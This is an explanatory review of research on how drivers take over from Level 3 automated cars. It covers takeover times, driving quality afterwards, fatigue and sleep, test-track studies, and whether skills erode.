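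If a severe failure leaves the system unable to keep driving, the driver cannot rely on the ten seconds. The relevant takeover times are then those from urgent experiments, which average 2.25 seconds among the people who responded. At 130 km/h, the car travels about 81 metres in that time.

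## How well do people drive just after taking over?

Drivers who have just taken over tend to drive worse than people who were driving all along. In the experiments they react later, and in some experiments they also brake harder and pass closer to the obstacle. Their steering takes roughly eight to forty seconds to settle. But people driving manually also crash when the hazard is difficult enough, so automation does not explain every bad takeover.

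### Hands on the wheel

A driver can take hold of the wheel without knowing what is happening on the road. In *What determines the take-over time?*, Zeeb, Buchner and Schrauf (2015) proposed that two processes run at the same time after a takeover request. In one, the driver returns their hands and feet to the controls, which takes almost no thought. In the other, the driver looks at the road, works out what is going on and decides what to do. If this is right, a distracting task should hardly delay the hands but should make the driving that follows worse.

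The same researchers tested this in 2016, in *Is take-over time all that matters?*. They put 79 people with an average age of 40 in a moving Mercedes-Benz simulator built around a real car. While the automated car drove at 120 km/h, 68 people wrote an email, read a news article or watched a video on a touch screen in the centre console, and the other 11 had no task. The critical takeover came in a bend where the lane markings faded. If the driver did nothing, the system switched itself off four seconds after the request. Once the system was off, a side wind of 10 m/s pushed the car to the left for ten seconds.

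The distracted drivers had their hands on the wheel after about 1.5 seconds, and drivers without a task did not differ significantly. Yet 37% of all the drivers had not steered or braked when the system switched off. Some may simply have used all the time they had. Among those who acted within the four seconds, people watching a video took 3.0 seconds and people without a task took 1.9 seconds.

The groups' driving differed in the wind. Drivers who had been reading the news strayed an average of 28 cm from the centre of the lane and those who had been watching a video strayed 29 cm, compared with 20 cm for drivers who had no task. Drivers who had been writing emails did not differ significantly from those without a task.

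Nine centimetres is small compared with the 80 cm that a 1.9-metre-wide car has on each side in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane, and nobody in the experiment had an accident. The result still matters because drivers who returned their hands to the wheel equally fast went on to drive differently. It does not show how automation affected their driving, because the drivers without a task had also just taken over from an automated car.

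The drivers were poor judges of their own distraction. They rated the email as the most distracting task and the video as the least.

Looking up clearly helped at a later takeover, where the lane ended at roadworks and the car slowed down well in advance. Of the drivers without a task, 36% took over before the takeover request, compared with 11% of those with the email task, 5% with the video task and none with the news task.

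UN Regulation 157 lets the system hand over control during a transition demand once the driver is holding the wheel and facing the road. Most of the distracted drivers studied by Zeeb and colleagues would probably have met both conditions within two seconds, but many of them had not begun to steer by then.

### How researchers measure takeover quality

*Towards standardized metrics for measuring takeover performance in conditionally automated driving* (Cao, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 71 papers that measured both the speed and the quality of takeovers. The table shows how many papers used each of several main measures.

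| Measure | What it records | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Lane deviation | How much the car wanders from side to side, usually as a standard deviation | 19 |
| Minimum time to collision | The closest the car came to hitting something, in seconds | 17 |
| Peak steering | The largest angle to which the driver turned the wheel | 8 |
| Steering reversals | How often the driver turned the wheel one way and then back | 8 |
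| Peak braking or acceleration | The strongest change of speed along the road | 7 |
| Crashes | The number of collisions | 7 |
| Mirror check | The time until the first look in a side mirror | 3 |

Because time to collision assumes that neither vehicle changes speed, a driver who is already braking hard is safer than the figure suggests.

Peak acceleration shows how close the tyres came to losing their grip. Tyres have to share their grip between braking and turning, so researchers often combine the two:

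combined acceleration = √(braking² + sideways acceleration²)

A driver who brakes at 6 m/s² while swerving at 6 m/s² reaches a combined acceleration of about 8.5 m/s². The limit for an ordinary car on a dry road is around 10 or 11 m/s². A driver close to that limit has little grip left to correct a mistake.

Time to stable control is how long it takes for steering, lane position or gaze to stop changing noticeably from one moment to the next. Researchers have no agreed way to decide when that happens. Even the simpler measures vary between papers. Cao and colleagues found that the steering movement counted as the start of a takeover ranged from 0.25 to 10 degrees.

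The papers rarely record mirror checks or crashes, the measures that come closest to showing whether a lane change was safe. A driver who swerves smoothly into an empty lane without looking scores well on nearly every other measure.

### Takeovers compared with manual driving

*Take over!* (Gold, Damböck and colleagues, 2013) compared people taking over with people who were already driving, using a moving BMW simulator with a 180-degree view. The car travelled at 120 km/h in the right-hand lane of a three-lane motorway, behind another car that suddenly swerved into the middle lane and revealed a crash either five or seven seconds ahead. The middle lane was clear, so the driver could stop or go round.

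In the automated car, 32 BMW employees did a visual search task on a screen for 30 seconds at a time, half of them holding the screen. After about 14 minutes, the car signalled them to take over with a tone and a symbol. Another 17 employees drove the same road themselves and got no warning when the crash appeared. The analysis covers 28 people from the automated car and 13 manual drivers. The researchers left out four people in the automated car because the crash had caught their attention, so the results are for thoroughly distracted drivers.

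| Group | Drivers analysed | Average peak acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Taking over, 5 s | 15 | 6.8 m/s² |
| Manual, 5 s | 5 | 2.9 m/s² |
| Taking over, 7 s | 13 | 5.7 m/s² |
| Manual, 7 s | 8 | 1.8 m/s² |

Drivers who took over with seven seconds' notice reached about twice the peak acceleration of manual drivers who had five seconds. More time made people less likely to brake, and manual drivers with seven seconds just steered round the crash. Three of the 15 people who had five seconds to take over came to a full stop or swerved onto the hard shoulder, even though the middle lane was free.

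Lack of time does not explain all of this. If a driver moves 3.5 metres sideways along a smooth S-shaped path, the peak sideways acceleration is

2π × 3.5 ÷ (time available)²

People who had seven seconds to take over first steered after 3.65 seconds on average, which left 3.35 seconds. The formula gives a required acceleration of about 2 m/s² for that time, which is close to the manual drivers' figure. The average of 5.7 m/s² must come from braking or from steering much harder than necessary.

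That average probably describes few of the drivers, because the standard deviation was 3.9 m/s², very large on a scale that ends at about 10 or 11. Most likely, some drivers braked almost as hard as the car could while others steered round quite calmly. If so, seven seconds was enough for some drivers but far too little for the rest.

Most drivers who changed lanes after taking over used the side mirror and the indicator, but only a minority looked over their shoulder. Gold and colleagues warn that a car in the blind spot could have led to a collision with either time budget. They did not track the eyes of the manual drivers, so it is unknown whether they checked more carefully.

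The manual groups are very small, and one of the five drivers given five seconds began to react 3.7 seconds before the crash came into view. The manual drivers also heard no alarm and had no task to distract them, so automation was not the only difference between them and the drivers who took over.

### When manual drivers crash too

Radlmayr, Gold and colleagues (2014) removed most of that problem in a BMW simulator follow-up, *How Traffic Situations and Non-Driving Related Tasks Affect the Take-Over Quality*, by playing the same alarm to everyone and giving the manual drivers a task too. They divided 48 BMW employees into three groups of 16. One group drove manually while doing a memory task. The other two took over from an automated car, one after the same memory task and the other after a visual search task.

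Everyone faced four scenes at 120 km/h, each with two crashed cars 233 metres, or seven seconds, ahead. In three scenes, the road was otherwise empty. In the fourth, the crash blocked the middle lane and other cars occupied the lanes on both sides, so at first the driver could only brake.

| In heavy traffic | Manual, memory task | Taking over from memory task | Taking over from visual task |
|---|---|---|---|
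| First braking or steering | 2.3 s | 2.9 s | 2.7 s |
| Average peak braking | 9.5 m/s² | 8.2 m/s² | 8.2 m/s² |
| Drivers who crashed | 4 of 16 | 3 of 16 | 8 of 16 |

The manual drivers braked hardest, so hard braking in this scene is not evidence of an effect of automation. A quarter of the manual drivers crashed. People doing the memory task did no worse with automation than when driving manually. Only the people who had been looking at a screen crashed significantly more often. These rates are very rough because the groups were so small. For example, 8 crashes among 16 people are compatible with a true rate from about 25% to 75%.

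The crashes in traffic probably had more to do with how drivers responded than with how soon. A driver braking at 7 m/s² needed 79 metres to stop, and could have waited 4.6 seconds before braking without hitting the crashed cars. On average, drivers made their first input about two seconds earlier. Some must have braked too gently at first or steered into a car beside them.

In the empty scenes, manual drivers braked at 3.2 to 4.2 m/s² and people taking over braked at 3.4 to 5.1 m/s², a much smaller gap than in the 2013 experiment. The scene with a crash in the right-hand lane can be compared fairly directly with the 2013 scenario, because the two are similar and both give drivers seven seconds. Manual drivers' braking peaked at only 1.8 m/s² in 2013, but at 4.2 m/s² in 2014, when they heard an alarm and had a memory task. People taking over reached 5.7 m/s² in 2013 and 3.9 or 5.1 m/s² in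 2014, depending on the task.

So a good part of the rough driving in the 2013 experiment may have come from a sudden alarm and a busy mind, either of which can also affect a manual driver. The comparison is not exact, because the 2014 figures leave out sideways acceleration and the 2014 drivers met four hazards and could learn from them.

The delay did persist, with manual drivers acting 0.3 to 0.7 seconds sooner in all four scenes. At 120 km/h, a car travels about 9 to 24 metres in that time. This is the clearest harm that can be attributed to automation itself in the experiment by Radlmayr and colleagues, because the alarm and the scene were the same for everyone and one automated group had the same task as the manual drivers.

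Other experiments have also found that drivers perform worse after taking over than manual drivers do. Venturer's *Literature Review of Handover Issues*, produced for a British driverless car project, describes a 2009 experiment by Merat and Jamson in which drivers responded to the handover signal immediately but braked less effectively than manual drivers. *Takeover performance evaluation using driving simulation* (Soares, Lobo and colleagues, 2021) cites two experiments, by Dogan and others and by Wu and others, in which people who had been busy with a task in an automated car tended to come closer to a collision than manual drivers did.

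The fairest comparison with manual driving depends on the question. A test of how automation affects people should give manual drivers the same alarm and the same task as standby drivers, as the 2014 experiment did. If the question is whether a Level 3 car is safe enough, the right comparison is the competent and careful driver described in Regulation 157, who would not do a memory task while driving at 120 km/h. The 2013 experiment is closer to that standard, and its results are less favourable to the standby driver.

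### How long steering and gaze take to settle

The longest estimate of how long drivers need to regain stable control comes from a University of Leeds study, *Transition to manual* (Merat, Jamson and colleagues, 2014). It reports results for 37 experienced drivers, aged 28 to 67, in a moving simulator built around a Jaguar. The automated car drove along a three-lane motorway at 70 mph (113 km/h). On one drive, the system handed over control every six minutes, so drivers could anticipate the handover. On another, it handed over control whenever the driver had looked away from the middle of the road for ten seconds. Each time, the driver kept control for a minute before the automation resumed. Drivers did not have to avoid a crash or other hazard during these handovers.

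The researchers divided the first minute of driving into five-second slices. During the first ten seconds, drivers made few steering corrections and the car hardly wandered. Both measures jumped between 10 and 15 seconds, then fell and levelled off after about 35 to 40 seconds, by which time the car had travelled more than a kilometre.

Merat and colleagues conclude that these drivers had not really resumed control in the first ten seconds, although they would look excellent if judged on lane deviation alone. A car that has been running straight down the middle of its lane will keep doing so for a while if nobody touches it.

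Drivers did better when they could predict the handover. They drove a little faster, made more small corrections and kept their eyes more steadily on the road. When the system switched off because they were looking away, their gaze remained erratic for up to 40 seconds. Part of that difference may be due to timing, since those handovers happened only when drivers were already distracted.

The Leeds experiment had no group that drove manually throughout, so the 40 seconds of unsettled steering cannot all be attributed to automation. People who have just joined a motorway or changed cars may also need a little time to settle. Unsettled steering also does not mean that the driver cannot cope. The wandering caused no reported accidents, and once the steering had settled, the standard deviation of lane position was between 10 and 20 cm.

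*Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* reported a much shorter time in 2024. Its two simulator experiments compared driving and bodily signals across successive two-second intervals after the takeover. Steering and speed settled within eight to ten seconds. Heart rate and skin conductance, a measure of sweating that rises with stress, took longer. Skin conductance was still changing in the intervals that began 10 and 12 seconds after the takeover. A driver whose steering and speed have settled can therefore still be under stress, though that does not necessarily mean they are driving poorly.

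The two estimates differ partly because the researchers measured different things. Lane position can keep drifting after the steering wheel has become fairly steady. The 2024 experiments also treated a signal as stable once its changes were no longer statistically significant. With few participants, a slow improvement can fall short of significance, so a signal can be counted as stable while it is still improving. Both estimates therefore depend on how stability was measured as well as on how people drove.

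Even the shorter estimate is longer than the warning drivers get in most experiments. The studies that the 2024 researchers reviewed gave drivers six seconds on average before the system reached its limit. Drivers in such experiments have to deal with the hazard while their driving is still unsteady, so steady steering on an empty road thirty seconds later is little evidence of how they handled the hazard.

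### Crash rates in simulators

Crashes are the plainest measure of takeover quality, but few researchers report them. Soares and colleagues reviewed 36 papers, all of which gave a takeover time, but only eight gave a crash rate. Four of the eight had no crashes. In the other four, the rate ranged from zero to 60%, depending on the time budget, the task and where drivers had been looking.

The average crash rate was 7.6% across the 22 experimental conditions with a known rate. This figure does not estimate a Level 3 owner's chance of crashing when taking over, because researchers choose hazards hard enough to show differences between drivers and often switch off equipment that would help. In the 2015 experiment by Zeeb and colleagues, other vehicles blocked the escape lane and the car's collision avoidance systems were off, because the researchers wanted an emergency that some drivers could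 not handle. Drivers who had paid the least attention to the road hit the obstacle in 45% of cases, compared with 15% for those who had paid the most.

Soares and colleagues also sorted the experimental conditions into groups with similar designs. Two groups had average takeover times of about 2.6 seconds, but crash rates of 15.4% and 1.7%. In the group with more crashes, drivers had a task in 72% of the conditions and definitely had none in only 6%. In the other group, they had none in 32%.

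The difference in crash rates is striking because the two groups responded equally fast. But the comparison is between separate experiments, so harder hazards may explain some of the difference, and the rates come from only ten conditions in one group and eight in the other. It is still hard to see how a carmaker could infer a crash rate from a takeover time.

### Knowing the situation and having capacity to spare

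Liang, Kästle and colleagues (2025), in *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, examined two factors other than speed that might affect the quality of a takeover. One is situation awareness, the driver's picture of the traffic, and the other is spare capacity, the driver's ability minus the demands of the task. For example, two drivers may both have seen the van in the next lane, but only one may have enough attention left to judge the gap while braking.

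The experiment took place in a fixed simulator at Delft and again used a motorway crash seven seconds ahead. Each of 57 drivers took over nine times, with three levels of traffic and three levels of difficulty in a memory task. Of these takeovers, 466 were usable. The researchers measured awareness and capacity with questionnaires and eye tracking. They trained a machine-learning model to predict how each takeover went, first from the driver's age, experience and driving style, and then with awareness or capacity added.

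Awareness mainly helped to predict how soon drivers responded. Capacity had more influence overall on takeover quality, measured by both drivers' ratings and the car's path. This fits the Leeds and BMW results fairly well. A driver may realise within a second or two that there is a crash ahead, but still has to find a gap, check the mirror and control the car all at once.

The finding shows only an association. Drivers filled in the questionnaire after each takeover, so a fright during the takeover may have led some to rate their own ability lower. The effect on speed was strongest for reflexive responses, which fits poorly with Zeeb and colleagues' view that drivers put their hands back on the wheel almost regardless of their state of mind.

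Spare capacity would also explain why some manoeuvres suffer more than others. In *Why is steering not the same as braking?*, a later experiment with 95 drivers, Zeeb and colleagues had people read or proofread a text on a tablet before a takeover. The more demanding task worsened both response and takeover quality when the driver had to steer, but had hardly any effect when the driver had to brake. Holding the tablet worsened takeovers in both cases, especially when steering. The researchers suggest that people who are deeply absorbed brake almost automatically to gain time. Drivers can brake with very little idea of what is going on, but they need to know whether another lane is free before steering into it.

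This makes hard braking an ambiguous measure of driving performance. It may be a sensible way for an unprepared driver to gain time, but it is dangerous for anyone close behind.

### Where more time helps and where it does not

Giving drivers more time to take over prevents crashes much more reliably than it restores normal driving. Soares and colleagues report an experiment by Wan and Wu in which the probability of a crash fell to nearly zero with time budgets above ten seconds, as one would expect, because a driver with that much time can start badly and still recover.

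The evidence on smooth driving is less consistent. According to Zeeb and colleagues, Damböck and others found in 2012 that drivers given six to eight seconds to take over drove no differently from manual drivers. But a year later, Gold and colleagues found a threefold difference in peak acceleration at seven seconds. Both experiments used distracted drivers, but the scenes differed, and small groups can easily miss or exaggerate a real difference. Seven seconds is therefore not the point at which the deficit disappears.

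With seven seconds instead of five, drivers first braked about a second later, so only half of the extra time was left for the manoeuvre. Their average peak acceleration fell from 6.8 to 5.7 m/s², a difference small enough to be due to chance.

A planned handover under Regulation 157 gives the driver considerably more time. With the minimum notice of 524 metres at 130 km/h, a driver who takes over after three seconds has about 11.5 seconds of driving left at that speed. That is longer than the eight to ten seconds that steering and speed took to settle in the 2024 experiments, but shorter than the 35 to 40 seconds found in the Leeds research. The shorter time is probably enough for following a motorway lane, but a driver who must also cross two busy lanes to reach the exit would be better off with the longer one. A carmaker could easily provide it, since the exit's location is known in advance.

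Extra warning time helps little if the driver spends it finishing a film, or if cars alongside block the way and do not move on. In the heavy traffic scene from 2014, seven seconds was already enough time to stop, yet a quarter of the manual drivers crashed. The simulated car left all the braking to the driver. A car that began to brake by itself, as Regulation 157 requires when the lane is blocked, would have protected even drivers who did not yet know which way to steer, provided they did not switch the system off first.

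## Do drivers still respond well after long, uneventful trips?

Long automated trips make many people sleepy within about half an hour. Drivers who stay awake usually take over adequately, but those who wake from sound sleep make more mistakes and drive badly for several minutes. Nearly all of this evidence comes from volunteers who knew that takeover requests would come, so it is a weak guide to how an owner would respond after months without an unexpected request.

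### How soon drivers get tired

*Asleep at the automated wheel* (Vogelpohl, Kühn and colleagues, 2019) compares how tiredness builds up in automated and manual driving. *Tiredness and level 3*, from the German insurers' accident research body (UDV), describes the same experiment in more detail.

Sixty people aged 18 to 87 used a fixed driving simulator at the Technical University of Braunschweig. Half had slept for just under five hours the night before, were told to avoid caffeine, and came between 8 pm and midnight. The other half had slept for nearly eight hours and came during the day. In each half, 15 people drove and 15 sat in a car that drove itself at 120 km/h, without a phone or anything else to do. Every five minutes, trained observers watched each person's face on camera for a minute, counted signs such as yawns and slow blinks, and gave a score from 0 (alert) to 8 (extremely tired).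 A score of 3 meant the person was moderately tired and had a glazed stare or closed their eyelids for half a second or more.

| Time until half the drivers were moderately tired | Automated car | Manual car |
|---|---|---|
| Short of sleep | About 20 minutes | About 40 minutes |
| Rested | About 35 minutes | Not within the hour |

Some people in the automated car closed their eyes for long periods or fell asleep.

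Drivers get drowsy more often when they sit idle than when they read or watch a film, as they may on an ordinary Level 3 trip. In a simulator experiment with 48 people, 27% of those who oversaw the automated system showed signs of drowsiness, compared with 6% of those who watched videos or read on a tablet. Level 2 drivers are more prone to drowsiness because they have to supervise. *Supervision of a self-driving vehicle unmasks latent sleepiness* found that people who had kept to their usual sleep schedule felt sleepier and fell asleep more often when supervising a self-driving car than when driving.

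Holding a phone delays a takeover by about a second, but it may also keep the driver awake. UDV suggests that the car could provide the distraction itself. The car could then switch it off when the driver has to take over.

### Taking over when tired

The Braunschweig drivers got their takeover request, or a similar warning if they were driving manually, when heavy rain began. Five seconds later the car in front braked from 120 to 80 km/h. For the sleep-deprived drivers, the observers triggered the request when the driver seemed moderately tired. The rested drivers got theirs after about an hour.

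According to UDV, 90% of the tired drivers in the automated car looked at the road within a second. They had their hands and feet on the controls after 3 to 4 seconds and had switched the system off after 6 to 7 seconds. They took 12 to 15 seconds to glance at the mirror and the speedometer, which UDV treats as a sign that they had understood the situation. UDV therefore recommends a warning of 12 to 15 seconds for tired drivers and for anyone who has been driven for more than half an hour.

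However, how soon drivers glance at the speedometer is a doubtful test of whether they understand the situation. *Asleep behind the automated wheel*, a conference abstract by Vogelpohl, Kühn and colleagues, reports that drivers first glanced at it after 12.2 seconds when taking over from automation and after 10.4 seconds when driving manually. The manual drivers had already been watching the road, so they can hardly have needed ten seconds to understand what was happening. Drivers probably look at the speedometer when they have a moment to spare.

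Lack of sleep affected some drivers much more than others. Sleep-deprived drivers took an average of 3.2 seconds to switch the system off, compared with 2.4 seconds for rested drivers after the long trip. Vogelpohl and colleagues attribute the difference to about 30% of the sleep-deprived group. The sleep-deprived drivers' times also varied more than twice as much as those of the rested drivers.

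The tired drivers still handled the braking car about as well as the manual drivers. They were more likely to stay behind it than to overtake, which seems sensible for a driver who has just looked up at the road.

UDV still concludes that a Level 3 trip with nothing to do should last no more than 15 minutes. That limit is stricter than the takeover results require, because it is based on when tiredness scores began to climb rather than on any decline in takeover performance. However, the experiment was designed to avoid extreme tiredness. The sleep-deprived drivers got their takeover request as soon as they were moderately tired, so the results don't show how they would have responded an hour later. UDV also notes that shift workers and lorry drivers may build up a larger sleep deficit over several days.

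Other studies of long drives have given mixed results. In *Effect of prolonged periods of conditionally automated driving* (2019), a quarter of participants in a condition designed to tire them showed strong signs of fatigue or fell asleep, mostly after 20 to 40 minutes. After an hour, their group took over no worse than an alert group. But the tiredness came and went, so some who had nodded off at minute 30 may have been awake again when the takeover request came. *From partial and high automation to manual driving* (Naujoks, Höfling and colleagues, 2018) studied 64 people who rode for one or two hours with their own smartphones, and found that the length of the drive did not affect how they took over.

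By contrast, in two experiments cited in *Automation Aftereffects* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2022), drivers swerved harder and crashed or lost control more often after a longer period of automation. One experiment compared ten minutes with an hour, and the other compared 25 minutes with 50. Having a phone to hand may explain why the drivers studied by Naujoks and colleagues did better, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure.

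### Waking up to a takeover request

Level 3 drivers are not allowed to sleep, but some will fall asleep anyway. Researchers in L3Pilot, a European project on Level 3 driving, discovered this by accident while studying how people's behaviour changes with repeated use. They gave 30 people six drives of 30 to 90 minutes in a moving simulator with a Level 3 system. The car issued two to five takeover requests per drive, and each gave the driver 15 seconds to respond. The participants knew the rule because their instructions quoted the German Road Traffic Act, which lets drivers turn their attention away but requires them to stay alert enough to take over.

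Two of the drives were designed to be dull, and one of these began at 6 am after the drivers had slept no more than four hours. Wörle and Metz report in *Misuse or abuse of automation?* that 14 of the 30 drivers fell asleep during at least one of these drives, which recordings of their brain activity confirmed. The car issued 86 takeover requests on the early morning drive, 25 of them while the driver was asleep.

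After their first drive, 17 of the 30 said they would sleep at least very occasionally if they owned such a car, and 15 said so after the sixth. Of the 16 who were willing to sleep and answered the question after the last drive, 11 knew that sleeping was not allowed. In interviews, some said they would sleep only later on, for instance on a familiar route where the system had never asked them to take over. A reliable system would thus encourage drivers to sleep, which would make them useless as a fallback.

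People risk nothing by dozing off in a simulator, so these numbers are probably higher than they would be on the road. Only seven of the 22 people interviewed said they would really sleep.

When heavy rain triggered the takeover request, observers recorded driving errors by only 5 of the 13 people who had been asleep, but by 11 of the 15 who had been awake. Wörle and Metz suggest that people who are willing to sleep may be good at waking up, and one of the sleepers was a paramedic used to being on call. The takeovers were also designed to be easy, and light dozing counted as sleep. Participants chose whether to sleep, so the comparison cannot show how sleep affects a given driver.

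Wörle, Metz and Baumann (2021), in *Sleep inertia in automated driving*, tested 31 drivers in a simulator, both when alert and just after being woken. They woke the drivers only once their brain activity showed stable sleep. Fifteen seconds after waking, the drivers made more errors than they did when alert. They kept to their lane very badly for the first three minutes, which is five kilometres at 100 km/h. For at least ten minutes, they drove more slowly and held their speed less steadily.

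According to *Resync* (2021), a paper on ways of waking people in automated cars, sleep slowed reactions by about three seconds in an earlier experiment by Wörle and others (2020), and 60 seconds should be enough for such a driver to take over. That is six times the minimum wait in UN Regulation 157. People take longer still without time pressure. Diederichs, Hermanns and colleagues (2025) let nine people take over in their own time after a nap, over 33 drives. They took a minute and a half on average, and about three and a half minutes at most.

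Airlines limit pilots' naps to 40 minutes so that they do not reach deep sleep and wake up groggy, an effect called sleep inertia. Tomzig, Wörle and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic naps in automated driving*, tested whether the same limit would work in a car. On three evenings, 24 people who were short of sleep lay back in a simulator while it drove, and the car woke them after 20, 40 or 60 minutes. They took longer to take over after longer naps but did not make more errors. Errors depended on how deeply they had slept, and a very tired person can reach deep sleep well before 40 minutes, so a simple time limit would not protect a driver.

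This may also explain why *Sleep and take-over in automated driving* (2020) found no harm from short naps, since its participants were not short of sleep and may never have slept deeply.

*The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving* (Tomzig, Wörle and colleagues, 2025), a further analysis of the same drivers, found that after deeper sleep the brain still showed the slow waves typical of sleep while the heart beat faster, probably from stress. These drivers had 30 seconds to respond, on a straight road with no other traffic. The researchers recommend not waking people from deeper sleep if they must act at once. Under aviation guidelines, pilots should wait 15 to 20 minutes after a nap before returning to duty.

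In an approved Level 3 car, a sleeping driver may be more of a danger if they wake up than if they stay asleep. The car stops itself if the driver stays asleep, but if the driver wakes after five seconds, grips the wheel and looks ahead, the regulation allows the system to hand over control, even though the driver may be barely able to stay in lane.

### Takeovers in real cars

Most of these results come from simulators, where nobody can get hurt. To test people in a real car without relying on a prototype, researchers have a second person drive from the back with a hidden wheel and pedals. The participant sits in the driver's seat and believes the car is driving itself.

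For *It's about time!*, Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza (2022) used such a car on a Swedish test track. Their 48 participants, all Volvo employees with no role in developing automated driving, followed another car for 30 minutes at up to 70 km/h. The lead car then swerved aside and revealed a stationary dummy car three seconds ahead. Some participants had been driving with adaptive cruise control, which holds speed and distance but leaves steering to the driver. The others had been in the automated car, free to read or use a tablet, and got a takeover request 9 or 18 seconds before they would reach the dummy.

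| | Cruise control | Request at 9 s | Request at 18 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 15 | 17 | 16 |
| Average time to switch automation off | – | 4.4 s | 5.0 s |
| Average peak sideways acceleration | 2.1 m/s² | 2.5 m/s² | 1.5 m/s² |
| Crashes | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Drivers with the late request swerved slightly harder than those who had been steering all along, and drivers with the early request swerved less. The first difference is far smaller than the threefold difference Gold and colleagues found in a simulator with seven seconds' notice. Pipkorn and colleagues attribute the contrast mainly to timing. In most simulator experiments, the request and the hazard appear at the same time, so drivers are still reaching for the wheel when they should be steering. On the test track, drivers had at least six seconds to prepare before the hazard appeared. The lower speed must have helped too.

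The result supports the view that a standby driver is a sound fallback, but only when the car can give enough warning of a hazard, which it cannot do if a load has just fallen from a truck.

An earlier experiment used the same scene with a Level 2 system that worked almost perfectly and gave no warning. About a third of the drivers crashed after supervising it for 30 minutes, and those who crashed said they had expected the car to act. A clear request to take over evidently makes a great difference, but a Level 3 driver wouldn't get one for a hazard the system missed.

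The absence of crashes in 33 takeovers is also only limited evidence of safety. If 9% of such takeovers ended in a crash, there would still be about a 4% chance of seeing none in 33. The participants also knew that they had to be ready for a request at any moment, and two members of the research team sat behind them. Even so, one participant had both feet up on the seat and was using a phone and a notebook when the request came, and she needed extra time to put everything away.

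L3Pilot funded the second test-track experiment, *Automation Aftereffects*, which compared 4.5 minutes of automation with 14. Seventeen Volvo employees played a game on a tablet until they received a takeover request, 9 to 11 seconds before reaching traffic cones laid out like roadworks. They took over in 2.91 seconds on average after the short period and 3.53 after the long one. Nobody crashed, and drivers began to steer slightly earlier after automation than in manual driving. But they always did the manual run first, so they knew the cones better by the automated runs. They also drove a little faster and cornered a little harder after automation.

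On public roads, researchers can't put a dummy car in people's way, so they study non-urgent handovers. Near Stuttgart, 34 people did everyday tasks in normal motorway traffic, in a car with a concealed driver, and took over after about 5 or 15 minutes. As in the simulators, they were slower when they had to turn away from the road or were holding something, and the car then briefly wandered more in its lane. Pipkorn and colleagues cite another public-road study in which every driver took over safely and drove steadily within five seconds. Attention may take longer to recover, as drivers have needed at least 15 seconds to start watching the road ahead as much as they do in normal driving.

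### Why test drivers are a poor stand-in for owners

Companies testing prototypes in California reported some of the fastest average takeover times. The state requires them to report each time the automation disengages, and Dixit, Chand and Nair (2016), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, analysed the reports for September 2014 to November 2015. Google and Mercedes-Benz gave exact reaction times for 652 system failures. The average at each company was about 0.83 seconds, less than a third of the average in the 129-study meta-analysis.

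These drivers were paid to watch the road and had passed demanding training, which at Google included a rain simulator and other hazards. Google reported 69 occasions on which its drivers took over for safety without a request from the car. An owner reading a book would not have noticed the need to take over. When Google replayed the 69 occasions in simulation without the driver's takeover, 13 ended in a collision.

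Practice alone does not explain how quickly the drivers responded. The Mercedes-Benz prototypes disengaged about once every 1.6 km and Google's about once every 1,500 km, yet their drivers responded equally quickly. Both groups were watching while the cars drove themselves.

The setting also differed, since only 13 of the 652 failures happened on motorways, where Level 3 cars mostly operate. The average reaction time there was 1.0 second. Dixit and colleagues also found that reaction times grew longer as the cars covered more miles, which they put down to growing trust. If even paid observers relax as the technology improves, owners will probably relax more. But the link between miles and reaction times is only a correlation, and much else changed at these companies during the 15 months.

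Experts tend to stay alert even when they don't have to. In a study with a concealed driver, driving assessors who tried out automated lane keeping mostly kept watching the traffic and anticipating conflicts, although a Level 3 system would have let them stop. A carmaker that tests handovers on its own engineers may therefore be testing people who never stopped paying attention to the road.

### Whether practice lasts

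In the meta-analysis, drivers took over about a second faster the second time. Studies on real roads with concealed drivers also found that people responded faster over several rides. Part of the improvement comes from learning what the signal means and which button to press.

That kind of learning can fade quickly. In *Automation Aftereffects*, drivers had to hold down two buttons on the steering wheel for 0.6 seconds to switch the system off. All of them had practised this and managed it after the short period of automation, but after the long one, 4 of the 17 let go too soon and had to try again. Three of the four had the long period at the end of the test, longest after the practice, and Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that they had forgotten. Without those four, the average takeover time after the long period falls from 3.53 to 3.12 seconds, so most of the apparent effect of a longer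 ride came from trouble with the buttons. It is striking that any drivers slipped within half an hour, but four people are too few to establish how fast such habits fade.

Owners will often practise routine takeovers, because the car hands back control at the end of every motorway trip, but they will rarely practise taking over without notice while watching a film. To learn how long the benefit of an emergency drill lasts, researchers would have to train drivers, give them only routine takeovers for months, and then test them with an emergency takeover they don't expect.

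Drivers also watch the road less with repeated use. In the L3Pilot simulator, the people who said they would never sleep in such a car spent 62% of the automated time on other activities during their first drive and 87% during their sixth. The time they spent looking towards the windscreen fell from 34% to 20%. First-time users, who make up most of the samples in this field, are clumsier with the controls than owners will be, but they probably know more about the traffic around them.

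### Whether automation erodes driving skill

In the experiments described here, people drove less smoothly for seconds or minutes after a takeover, which could happen to even an excellent driver who had not been watching the road. None of the experiments measured a lasting loss of skill, which would show up as worse driving on an ordinary manual trip after months of letting the car drive.

The expectation that this will happen is inferred mainly from process plants, where Bainbridge made the case, and from aviation. When 16 airline pilots flew a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation, their handling of the aircraft had held up reasonably well. They had more trouble with mental tasks such as keeping track of their position without a map display and working out what to do next.

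If the same holds for drivers, owners of Level 3 cars will still steer and brake competently but may get worse at anticipating what other traffic will do, which is also the hardest part of a sudden takeover for a driver. Evidence from pilots cannot show this, because pilots train regularly and work in pairs. A direct test would compare the same people's manual driving before and after a year with a Level 3 car, alongside a control group of similar people without one.

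### Records from customers' cars

How owners respond on their own trips matters most, but Wörle and Metz wrote in 2023 that no real-life data on the use of Level 3 systems were available, because ordinary drivers did not yet commonly use them. The data they cite on Level 2 cars are not encouraging. In a 12-month study of 50 drivers, 57% of the safety-critical events that occurred with the system on involved misuse, such as doing something else or taking both hands off the wheel. In another study, 21 of 103 owners admitted tricking the system that checks whether they are holding the wheel, for instance by hanging a weight on it. Some of what counts as misuse at Level 2 is normal at Level 3, but owners who defeat a safeguard in a Level 2 car may well try to defeat those in a Level 3 car.

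Crash counts from Level 3 cars would be of limited use by themselves because they leave out successful handovers and near misses. A useful record would cover every takeover request, with its cause, the driver's response time and what the car did in the next half-minute. The data recorder in an approved car covers the cause and response time, but not how well the person then drove.

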